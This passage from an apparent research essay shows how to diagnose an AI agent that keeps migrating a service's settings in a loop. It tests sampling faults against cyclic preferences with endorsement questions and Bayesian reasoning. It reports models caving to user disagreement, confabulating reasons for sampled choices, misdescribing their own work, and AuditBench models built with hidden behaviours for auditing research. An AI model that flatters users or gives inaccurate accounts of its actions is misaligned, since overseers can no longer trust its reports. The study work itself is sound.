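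Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a larger experiment with real payments and 110 people, most of them students. They first asked whether each person wanted certain rules to make choices for them. Under the transitive rule, anyone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Under a circular rule, they would get C over A instead. They found that 83% of people wanted the transitive rule and 11% wanted the circular one.

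The same people then chose among gambles, and 43% of those who had accepted transitivity broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict on one screen and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Rule in conflict with the choices | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
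| Transitivity (41 conflicts) | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Reverse of transitivity (22 conflicts) | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

The last row shows that nobody revised their choices to fit the circular rule. If people were revising just to please the experimenter, they should have done so for this rule too.

The figures for transitivity are rough because there were only 41 conflicts. But Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time and found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. These were transitivity and the rule that adding a third option shouldn't change which of the first two a person picks.

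Herweg and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested four rules, including transitivity, and counted a violation as intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the rule. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Intentional violations were also more common than mistakes for transitivity alone. They left out the absurd reverse rules, whose presence may make the standard rules look better by comparison. They also chose gambles that let a person see, ticket by ticket, what they might regret. Because they made these and other changes at once, it isn't clear which one explains the different result.

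Regret gave people a reason to keep a choice that broke the rule. The storage agent has a similar reason for every reversal, since each one avoids a real fault. It may retract a reversal if the investigator shows it only an abstract rule about consistency, but keep the same reversal if shown the faults of each design, so it's worth trying both in separate sessions.

### The questions

The investigator saves a copy of the run just after each reversal and asks about that reversal alone:

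> Earlier in this task, the service's settings moved from a text file to a database. Was that change right, given what was known at the time? Think it over, then end your answer with "yes", "no" or "can't say".

A second copy gets the same opening with a different question:

> Should that change stand now? Think it over, then finish with yes, no or can't say.

The two answers can differ for good reasons. Moving the settings to the cache may have been right before the agent read that the server restarts every night, and wrong afterwards. An agent that answers yes to the first question and no to the second has learned something rather than admitted to a mistake.

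Once the investigator has answers about the single steps, a fresh copy gets the whole lap:

> The service's settings have moved from a text file to a database, from the database to an in-memory cache, and from the cache back to the text file. The requirements have not changed. Which of these three changes do you stand by? You can name all, some or none. Then say which design the service should use from now on.

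If the agent rejects one change and endorses the other two, those two give a complete ranking. If it rejects the return to the file, the cache ranks above the database and the database above the file, so the cache should come first. If it rejects the move to the database, the file should come first, and if it rejects the move to the cache, the database should. The design the agent names in its last sentence should be the one ranked first. If it isn't, the agent probably hasn't connected the two questions.

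The last change in the list returns to the starting design, so it may seem to be the mistake wherever the list starts. To control for this, the list should start from each of the three designs in a third of the sessions. If an agent always drops whichever change comes last, it is responding to the order of the list.

Herweg and colleagues let people revisit all their choices, including those that broke no rule. The investigator can likewise ask the agent about ordinary changes from the same run, such as renaming a function. If the agent takes back 40% of those too, its doubts about the loop are weaker evidence of a sampling fault.

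Each question needs its own copy of the agent, as in the pairwise comparisons. Even people may answer differently late in a long series. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants left 31% of conflicts unrevised at the first opportunity to revise and 40% at the last, a difference that could be chance. In a version with more conflicts to work through, the share rose from 33% to 65%, perhaps because participants were getting tired.

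### Four patterns of answers

Suppose the investigator asks the agent in half the sessions whether a reversal was right, and in the other half whether it was a mistake. The table gives invented results for four agents, averaged over the three reversals.

| Pattern | "Yes, it was right" | "Yes, it was a mistake" | Stands by all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disowns every step | 5% | 90% | 0% |
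| Endorses every step, rejects the lap | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Endorses every step and the lap | 90% | 10% | 85% |
| Answers follow the wording | 85% | 80% | 40% |

The first agent may have a sampling fault, but the investigator has to read its explanations to find out. If the agent says that the file was better than the database, the database better than the cache, and the cache better than the file, its stated preferences are also cyclic, but in the opposite direction from its changes. If it says that none of the changes was worth making, the designs may be nearly tied. A sampling fault is the best explanation when the agent says that it decided on one thing and did another.

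In the second case, the agent behaves like most people who break transitivity in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. It still accepts its reason for each choice, but it also accepts that the choices should form a ranking. The change it drops shows which ranking it would adopt. If it drops the return to the file in 34 of 40 sessions, the cache is fairly clearly its first choice. If it drops each change about equally often, it rejects the loop but has no ranking to replace it.

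Ignorance can also produce this pattern, if each step made sense when the agent knew about only one fault. The investigator can check for this by repeating the questions in a run where the agent had the fact sheet from the start.

An agent that endorses both the individual steps and the full cycle is the best candidate for a cyclic preference that survives reflection. But it could also regard the cycle as a useful experiment that happened to end where it began. To find out, the investigator can ask whether the service should go through the cycle again if nothing changes. An agent that had been experimenting would say no. If the agent says yes, knowing the resources another cycle would use, it endorses the cycle itself.

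The fourth agent says yes to almost anything. If a "no" to the mistake question counts as approval, it endorses its reversals 85% of the time under one wording and 20% under the other, an average of about 53%. The agent has given no usable judgement of the reversals, so the average shouldn't be read as mild endorsement. It could still have a strong preference that shows up when it chooses between designs.

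### Answer thrashing

The clearest known case of a model rejecting its own output is "answer thrashing", which Anthropic first described in Claude Opus 4.6 and which the system card for Claude Mythos Preview also reports. The model tries to write one word, writes a different one, notices the error, and repeats it when trying to correct it. It usually recovers and completes the task, but occasionally it stops trying to correct the error and returns an empty answer.

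The model writes an objection to the wrong word immediately after producing it, without being asked whether it endorses the word. This makes thrashing better evidence than an answer to an interviewer, whose question might suggest that something went wrong. Anthropic also averaged the model's internal activity over 40 examples and found that patterns associated with stubbornness and outrage rose at the first wrong answer and stayed high until the model recovered.

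Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, and doesn't expect to see it at an appreciable level in real use.

Anthropic first attributed thrashing to wrongly labelled answers in training, as in the geometry problem described earlier. It then found thrashing in other places, including variable names in code, where there is no labelled answer to get wrong. It now thinks that memorized sequences can cause the behavior more broadly. On this account, a model that has learned a sequence very well gives the next word in that sequence a high probability even when the reasoning just before it supports a different one. Anthropic bases this explanation on the variety of cases and doesn't report an experiment that tests it.

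A storage agent with the same fault would write that it was keeping the cache, migrate to the file anyway, object to having done so, and then do it again. The investigator can check the log for this pattern before questioning the agent. In the loop described so far, the agent recommends each migration in its reasoning before carrying it out, so the loop doesn't resemble thrashing.

### Why approval is weak evidence

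People often fail to notice when someone swaps their choice for another, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI-written replies. On four of each person's trials, the next page presented the rejected reply as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. One person chose a reply explaining that Venus appears as a bright star in the morning, then praised the rejected reply for its accuracy, although it was wrong.

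Wu gave fifteen language models a similar test. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu told the model in a friendly tone that it had preferred the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

To find out how the models noticed the false claim, Wu had them state their first choice without any reasoning. Four of the fifteen then accepted the claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. It had apparently been checking the claim against its written argument. Six models noticed the false claim nearly every time, with or without reasoning.

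Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly described the model's choice but said, without giving an argument, that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model of the thirteen tested this way gave in 91.4% of the time.

Models also accepted false claims more readily when their first preference was weak, which Wu defined as disagreeing with the preference human raters had recorded for the same pair. That definition doesn't measure how sure the model was, so the result doesn't show that the endorsement test is less reliable for near-ties, which looped options may well include. All fifteen models answered at temperature zero, and most are older than the ones behind current agents.

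A model can even take responsibility for words it didn't write. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word while the model was still writing. The 19 open-weight models tested reported a substitution in fewer than 0.1% of replies. When "scarf" replaced "the", Gemma 3 27B remarked on the odd word and said it had been trying to be playful. The models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and the repeated swaps often left them incoherent, so a larger agent reading a tidy log may do better.

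An investigator can avoid the tampering in these experiments, but random sampling creates the same problem without it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had identical text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice that differed from the other runs'. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

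Shkolnikov then let sampling pick an option and added that option to the history. The models' later answers agreed with it in about 99% of runs. Their explanations also followed it, although no reason had produced the choice. When the history already contained both a choice and a reason for it, the models repeated that reason.

This weakens a prediction in the earlier table of hypotheses, that an agent with a sampling fault will call its reversals a mistake. An agent does call them that in answer thrashing. But if the storage agent moves to the database because it was almost equally likely to pick either option, it may afterwards explain the move as fluently as if it had always wanted a database. So a yes is compatible with every hypothesis. A no is more informative if the agent volunteers it, and much less so if the question hints that the investigator expects one.

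### Controls for the endorsement questions

In the first control, the investigator shows the agent its log and asks about a reversal it never made, such as a move straight from the file to the cache. The agent should answer that this didn't happen. If it defends the invented reversal in 6 of 20 sessions, it isn't reading its log carefully enough for its other answers to be good evidence.

A second kind of invented reversal doesn't require the log. The investigator prepares two copies of the service with no history. The question says that the settings have moved from the file to the database in one copy, and from the database to the file in the other. The files in each copy match what the question says. An agent that judges the designs on their merits should approve of one move and reject the other.

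Let h be the share of sessions in which the agent approves of the real reversal, and f the share in which it approves of the opposite one. Suppose it says yes regardless in a share a of sessions, and in the rest it approves of exactly one direction. Then:

$$h + f = 2a + (1 - a) = 1 + a, \qquad a = h + f - 1$$

In the sessions where the agent does judge the designs, it approves of the real reversal at the rate (h − a)/(1 − a). If h is 90% and f is 10%, a is zero and the 90% needs no correction. If f is 60% instead, the agent says yes regardless in half of the sessions and approves 80% of the time in the other half. If h is 95% and f is 90%, the agent judges the designs in only 15% of sessions, or three out of 20. The formula doesn't separate a habit of saying yes from a habit of approving whatever design is now in place, but in either case the answers aren't about the merits of the move.

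Shkolnikov's result suggests another check. The investigator restarts the agent 40 times from just before the reversal, removes the reasoning that led to each decision, and asks the agent whether the decision was right. Suppose the agent moves to the database in 24 runs and keeps the file in 16. If it approves of moving in 23 of the 24 and of staying in 15 of the 16, it is approving whichever choice it made. If it approves of moving in 22 of the 24 but of staying in only 4 of the 16, it favours the database even in the runs where it kept the file.

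Testers can measure how much of an agent's approval comes from attachment to its own visible answers by telling it that another agent made the reversal. If the agent approves 90% of the time when told the reversal is its own and 50% of the time when told it is another agent's, with the same facts in view, the 50% is the better guide to what it thinks of the designs.

The wording should give "right" and "mistake" equal weight, as in the earlier table, and should not reveal the investigator's opinion, because two sentences of disagreement were enough to sway most of the models Wu tested. Asking "Why do you keep going back to the file?" reveals an opinion, and so does calling the migrations "fixes".

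Wu's result with DeepSeek-R1 is the reason to ask the agent both with and without the history. An agent with the history can repeat its old argument from the log, while an agent without it can't check the question's description of the reversal and may simply accept it. The result is most convincing when the agent approves the real reversal in both conditions and also rejects its opposite.

Two directions, two authors, two wordings and two kinds of context make 16 versions of the question for each reversal, or 48 for the lap. Running each version five times takes 240 sessions. The half that include the full log will cost far more, so an investigator with a small budget could run the versions without it first and stop if the agent approves of everything.

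Mongin (2019) argues for a related kind of screening in research on people. On this view, researchers should use people's reflective judgements as well as their choices, and pay special attention to people whose earlier answers identify them as rational. If these people endorse a way of choosing, that is a reason to take it seriously. Similarly, an agent's endorsement should count only if the agent has also rejected the invented reversals and answered consistently across wordings. The screening can't require transitive preferences, because that would exclude every agent that endorses its own cyclic preferences.

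### Preferences an agent disowns but acts on

An agent can disown a reversal and still make it again. In answer thrashing, the model rejects a word and then writes it again. Anthropic's card also describes Mythos Preview trying to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The model wrote several times that it was stuck and claimed to give up, but it kept going and reworked one trivial version of the proof 56 times.

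People also break rules they accept. Those who wanted one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's standard rules to choose for them broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't want it, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing that someone accepts transitivity therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether their choices will be cyclic.

Similar evidence comes from Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, which tested two early versions of Mythos Preview for Anthropic. The model's reports of which tasks it preferred were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks but didn't pick them over concrete and simple ones.

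So the objection is sound as far as behavior goes. If a cyclic preference is a stable disposition to choose, an agent can have one and sincerely reject it, much as a smoker can reject smoking. Someone who thinks a preference is a judgement about which option is better may reply that the agent's real preference is the one it states on reflection, and that the loop is closer to a bad habit. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) lean this way in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They treat people's first choices between gambles as possibly mistaken, show them where those choices conflict, and use the reconsidered choices as the better measure of what they want.

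The disagreement affects how to fix the storage agent. If the agent follows its own verdict after giving it, showing it the whole lap may be enough to end the loop. Otherwise, the fix has to come from outside the agent.

The investigator can test this by letting copies of the run continue. Suppose 20 copies answer the question about the whole lap, and 18 say that the service should stay with the cache. The investigator puts the settings in the cache for these 20 copies and for 20 others that never got the question, then asks all 40 to carry on with the task. If 15 of the first group leave the cache anyway, the disposition to switch is stronger than the verdict. If only 3 leave, compared with 17 in the second group, asking the question has stopped the loop in most copies.

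Asking may have done so by giving the agent a verdict to follow, whatever its merits. Wu cites earlier work in which people who accepted a swapped choice between two faces went on to favour the face they had originally rejected. The investigator can check for this with a third group of copies, replacing the agent's verdict with one it rarely gives, such as staying with the database, and starting these copies with the settings in the database. If they stay with the database as reliably as the first group stayed with the cache, the agent is following the last verdict in its context, whether or not that verdict was its own.

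## Combining the tests into a verdict

Running every test in full takes several hundred sessions for a single loop, but an investigator can find the cause of some loops in the first hour. It makes sense to start with the checks that need few sessions and are likely to identify the cause, and to stop once the remaining tests couldn't change what anyone would do about the loop.

### The order of work

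*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) gives an exact rule for a simpler version of this problem, in which a device has exactly one faulty part and each check has a fixed cost and shows for certain whether its part is the faulty one. To minimize the average cost, a repairer divides each part's probability of being faulty by the cost of checking it, and starts with the highest ratio. The same rule works for time. Suppose that checking the harness takes one hour and finds the cause of 30% of loops, while clean starts take three hours and find the cause of another 45%. The harness check has the higher ratio, and testing takes 3.1 hours on average if it goes first (1 + 0.7 × 3), compared with 3.55 if the clean starts do (3 + 0.55 × 1).

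A looping agent doesn't fit these assumptions, because a loop can have two causes and most test results only make a cause more or less likely. Ünlüyurt (2025) notes in *Sequential testing problem* that when results depend on one another, finding the order that takes the least effort is NP-complete even for simple systems. No known method is therefore fast on every large case, but this hardly matters with six steps, which have only 720 possible orders. The main obstacle is that nobody has measured the probabilities, so the order below is a matter of judgment.

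| Step | End the investigation if | Otherwise move on when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harness, tools and user prompts | Repairing a fault ends the loop | Two full laps show no outside trigger |
| 2. Seeds and temperature | The default temperature ends the loop and runs return to normal length | 20 restarts before each reversal are complete |
| 3. Clean start from each option | The agent settles on the same design from all three | 20 sessions from each start are complete, with the fact sheet |
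| 4. Pairwise questions | The agent ranks the designs consistently but rejects whichever is in place | The loop sum is two standard errors from 2, or each pair has 400 answers |
| 5. Predictions | The agent's moves match its answers in both directions | 60 runs of the six switches are complete |
| 6. Endorsement | The agent defends a reversal it never made | Each version of the question has five answers |

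An investigator should check the harness first because a fault there can look like almost any other problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug instead cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its own staff. The investigator should therefore reproduce the loop on the exact version the user had.

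Some faults occur only when a particular model runs in a particular harness. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) collects 255 of these from four agent tools and frameworks. In one, a helper agent read the main agent's history as instructions to itself and started a helper of its own, which led to endless delegation. The study also found that users and developers often disagree about where the fault lies, so for a looping agent it's more useful to ask which repair would end the loop.

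A harness can be faulty even if its code contains a limit. In one project that Hou and colleagues examined, the program keeps calling the model as long as the model's output includes a web search request. The code has a break command, but it exits only an inner loop. Their scanner also leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons that don't show in the code, so a clean scan can't rule out a loop like the storage agent's.

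Varying the seeds comes next, before the clean starts, because it needs only a saved copy of the run, while clean starts need three versions of the service and a fact sheet. The pairwise questions may use less computing than either, but they come fourth because circular answers wouldn't explain a loop that ends when the context is cleared. The predictions follow because they depend on those answers, and endorsement comes last because it is the weakest evidence.

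An investigator can often end a step early. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald worked out how to check results after every trial without raising the error rate, and *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality* (2025) proves that his method is optimal for two symmetric yes-or-no hypotheses. Suppose the agent makes the loop's next move in either 80% or 20% of clean sessions. Each session changes the odds between these two hypotheses by a factor of four, and the investigator can stop when one outcome has occurred three more times than the other. This rule has an error rate of 1 in 65 and takes about five sessions on average.

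This shortcut is better for ending an investigation than for confirming a cycle. An agent that moves exactly half the time will also reach a lead of three, after nine sessions on average, and one time in eight it will do so in the loop's direction from all three starts. If the shortcut seems to show a cycle, the investigator should finish the 20 sessions.

### The storage agent's verdict

Suppose the investigator finds no fault in the harness and moves on to the other tests. Every figure in this example is invented. The investigator starts by thinking that there is a 70% chance of a sampling pathology, a 25% chance of a near-tie or a mixture of orderings, and a 5% chance of a cyclic preference. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis H after a result E:

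$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{\sum_{H'}P(H')\,P(E\mid H')}$$

The likelihood P(E | H) is the chance of seeing result E if hypothesis H is true. For each result, the table gives the three likelihoods, in the same order as the hypotheses, and each hypothesis's probability after that result.

| Result (all figures invented) | Likelihoods | Sampling pathology | Near-tie or mixture | Cyclic preference |
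|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | – | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Loop survives at T = 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| Loop survives clean starts | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| Answers break the triangle condition | 0.02, 0.03, 0.7 | 1% | 2% | 97% |

For the first result, the products are 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14, 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. They add up to 0.23, so the probability of a cyclic preference is 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%. Sampling is still the best explanation, even though the result is four times as likely under a cyclic preference, because sampling had a prior probability of 0.70 and a cyclic preference had only 0.05.

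The calculation leaves out state-dependent preferences, which can fit the results of the first two tests as well as cyclic ones. If the investigator gives both explanations the same starting weight and the same likelihoods for those tests, each has a probability of 36% after the clean starts. The pairwise answers distinguish them, because an agent with state-dependent preferences should rank the designs consistently when none is in place. If circular answers have a likelihood of 0.03 under state-dependent preferences, the probability of that explanation falls to 4%, and the probability of cyclic preferences ends at 93% instead of 97%.

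If the loop survives at T = 1 but vanishes when the investigator clears the context, the likelihoods for the second result become 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, each 1 minus the earlier value. The probability of a sampling pathology rises to 76%, that of a near-tie or mixture is 21%, and that of a cyclic preference falls to 2%. Even if the pairwise answers then violated the triangle condition, the probability of a cyclic preference would reach only 44%, so the investigator can skip the pairwise questions and try a repair.

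Cutting the repeated laps from the live run and letting it continue may only delay the next loop, since Duan and colleagues found that such loops tend to begin when a model is stuck. If the first loop took 60 steps to appear, ten steps without a loop after this repair are hardly evidence that it worked.

### Tests that share their mistakes

Multiplying likelihoods assumes that, once the cause is known, one result doesn't help predict the next. This assumption can fail badly in medical testing. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses data on patients who took the same stool test twice. The first test caught nine of ten bowel cancers. If the second had been independent, the two together should have caught 99%. They caught 90%, because the second test missed the same patient as the first. Ten cancers is a small sample, but the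 overlap makes sense, because whatever hid the cancer from one test probably hid it from the other.

The storage agent's tests use the same model, and probably the same fact sheet and some of the same wording. If the sheet describes the faults in a way that makes each design look worse than the next one in the loop, an agent with a consistent ranking might still circle in the clean starts and give circular answers. The investigator would then count the effects of one badly written sheet as two independent pieces of evidence.

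The investigator can treat the two tests as one by counting only the pairwise answers, not the clean starts, which gives an 87% probability of a cyclic preference. Even this may be too high. If an agent without cyclic preferences circled in the clean starts, something probably misled it and could do so again. Raising such an agent's chance of giving circular answers from 0.02 or 0.03 to 0.3 lowers the final figure to 74%. If the answers only repeated the result of the clean starts, the figure would stay at 55%.

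The investigator can reduce the overlap by having a different person write the descriptions for each test, working from the code, not the earlier sheet. Each test also needs its own sessions, because Kumaran and colleagues found that models tend to stick to earlier answers they can see. The shared model is harder to deal with, since testing a different model would not test this agent.

The predictions are useful partly because the agent has to act on real code. Suppose 51 of the 60 switches match the predictions, with likelihoods of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 for a result that good. If someone else has rewritten the fact sheet for those runs, this result raises the 87% back to 97%. The investigator can then reasonably conclude that the storage agent has a cyclic preference.

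### Why endorsement counts for little

If the agent endorses all its reversals, the investigator might use likelihoods of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. These would raise the probability of a cyclic preference from 55% to 63%, or from 97% to 98%. The likelihoods are close together because a model can justify even a randomly sampled choice, as Shkolnikov found.

Disapproval is also easy to elicit. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers, and they changed 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false. A storage agent that takes back one reversal in ten may only be reacting to the question.

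### When the results conflict

Suppose the loop vanishes at T = 1, but the pairwise answers are circular. These two results alone give probabilities of 46% for a sampling pathology, 25% for a near-tie or mixture and 29% for a cyclic preference, which don't settle the question. The conflict often comes from counting laps. An agent that has a 0.75 probability of following the circle at each choice has a loop sum of 2.25, which breaks the triangle condition, yet it completes a lap in only 42% of runs. The investigator should compare each reversal in the restarts with the matching pairwise answer. If both are near 75%, the results don't conflict. If the reversals are near 50%, the pairwise questions are probably creating the circle, as they can at temperature zero.

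The opposite conflict is harder to resolve. The loop persists at higher sampling temperatures and after clean starts, but the agent ranks the database first, the cache second and the file last. When the calculation includes state-dependent preferences, they are the most likely explanation at 47%, and the probability of a cyclic preference falls to 15%. The agent's answers to the questions about replacing a current design should settle whether its preferences are state-dependent.

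If those answers are consistent too, the harness is worth checking again, because every run so far has gone through it. The bug in Claude Code didn't affect Anthropic's API, which programs use to call the model directly. Sending the saved context straight to the model might therefore end a loop that persisted in every other test.

The questions may also have measured something other than what drives the run. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies how the method of asking affects the gap between models' stated and revealed preferences. In one method it describes, models pick the more important of two values without any context, then choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Each action can support several values, so a model's ranking of values has to be inferred from its choices, and that inference could account for some of the gap. The storage questions avoid this problem by using the same designs throughout,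 but Zhou and Ackerman found that even very consistent choices didn't predict how well models worked. If answers and actions still disagree after these checks, the remedy should be based on the actions, because they are what affect the user.

### Matching the remedy to the verdict

| Verdict | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Harness fault | Repair it, and put a limit on the path that repeats | A limit in the wrong place does nothing |
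| Sampling pathology | Restore the default temperature, cut the repeated text, or retrain the model | The loop may return in a long run |
| Near-tie | Keep the current design unless another is clearly better | Locks in whichever design came first |
| Mixture of orderings | State one order of priorities and keep it in the context | Someone has to choose the order |
| State-dependent preference | Have a fresh session choose among all the designs before building | New faults found later may go unfixed |
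| Cyclic preference | Have a person rank the designs or rule one out | The agent may circle again on other options |
| Undetermined | Stop after the second lap and give a person the record | Takes someone's time on every loop |

Fixes for sampling have drawbacks. Liquid AI calls penalties on repeated text a band-aid that can make a model's answers worse. Its training method cut looping in Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding, but training for too long tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Raising the temperature can also hurt performance. Once training had removed the loops, both models Liquid AI tested did worse as the temperature approached 1. Before training, looping at low temperatures had hidden the harm from randomness.

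If the agent has a mixture of rankings, putting speed first on some occasions and safety first on others, a single ranking fitted to its pooled answers may match neither. Chawla and colleagues point out that researchers routinely fit a single ranking and treat cycles as noise around it. Rather than write the fitted ranking into the agent's instructions, the person who owns the service should decide whether speed or safety matters more.

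If the verdict is undetermined, halting the agent automatically is a reasonable stopgap. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector* is on by default and can stop a run, but for a loop like the storage agent's, the harness would have to count how often the agent returns to the same design. The harness should also leave the service on a design that passed its tests.

Investigators should guard more against mistaking a cyclic preference for a sampling fault than against the reverse, because that mistake is harder to notice. Raising the temperature may hide the loop without fixing its cause. If the investigator mistakes a sampling fault for a cyclic preference, someone wastes an hour ranking designs, but the loop visibly continues.

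Let F be the cost of wrongly treating a loop as a cyclic preference and M the cost of missing a real one. Treating it as a cyclic preference is the cheaper bet when its probability p satisfies:

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a cyclic preference is four times as bad as wrongly diagnosing one, the threshold is 20%. The storage agent's probability of having a cyclic preference is 17% after the first result, just below the threshold, and 55% after the second. A developer who only wants to stop the loop could write the ranking at that point and skip the remaining tests. If the ranking stops the loop, that doesn't prove the preference was cyclic, because a clear ranking would also settle a near-tie or a mixture. Anyone who wants to report that a model has cyclic preferences needs a much higher threshold, perhaps 95%, and should apply it after correcting for shared wording.

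### Calibrating the tests on agents with known causes

The likelihoods in the storage example are guesses. Researchers could replace them with measurements by building agents that loop for a known reason, running the same tests on all of them and counting the results.

Related fields already build test cases with known answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, to measure which auditing tools find them. *AgenTracer* (2025) inserts errors into successful agent runs, so the step that caused the failure is known in advance. The closest precedent is *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which trained an open model to have each of two chosen levels of risk aversion. Its method recovered both levels from choices the model hadn't seen in training.

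For loops, each cause needs its own kind of agent:

- For a sampling pathology, a small reasoning model that loops under greedy decoding, or an agent whose history already contains several laps.
- For a near-tie, an agent choosing among three designs that differ only in name.
- For a mixture, a harness that gives the agent one of three priority orders at random before each review.
- For a state-dependent preference, a model trained to criticize whichever design is in place.
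- For a cyclic preference, a model trained on many differently worded choices of B over A, C over B and A over C.

The set also needs agents with a broken harness, and agents that have a consistent ranking and don't loop. The demonstration agent for the OpenHands detector would be no use here. It follows an instruction to run the same command five times, and would presumably give that instruction as its reason for looping.

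The builders have to confirm that each agent loops for the intended reason. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened AuditBench models and kept only seven that clearly showed their hidden behavior. For their own experiments, they paired each model with a control that had similar training but lacked the hidden behavior. A model trained toward cyclic choices needs a control trained on the same questions with consistent answers, because the training itself could change how an agent behaves.

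How the builders produce a cause will also affect the results. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested found the hidden behavior in 58% of runs overall, but in 87% on one group of models that had learned it from written descriptions. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. They also found that tools that worked well alone often failed to help the AI investigator using them. So it's worth building each cause in at least two ways, and measuring both how often each test is right and whether whoever runs the tests reaches the right verdict.

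Suppose 40 agents with a sampling pathology go through the clean starts, and 12 of them keep looping. The likelihood is then 0.3 instead of the example's 0.1, which lowers the probability of a cyclic preference after that step from 55% to 39%. Very small likelihoods take more agents to measure. If none of the 40 gives circular answers, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Using 7% for both of the other hypotheses lowers the final probability from 97% to 93%. Recording all the results for each agent would also show how often two tests go wrong together, so nobody would have to guess how far to discount them.

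The starting probabilities have to come from a sample of ordinary loops that someone has fully investigated. Calibration agents can't supply them, because their builders decide how many of each kind to make. If cyclic preferences caused 1% of ordinary loops instead of 5%, the storage agent's three results would put the probability of cyclic preferences at 87% instead of 97%, with the same likelihoods.
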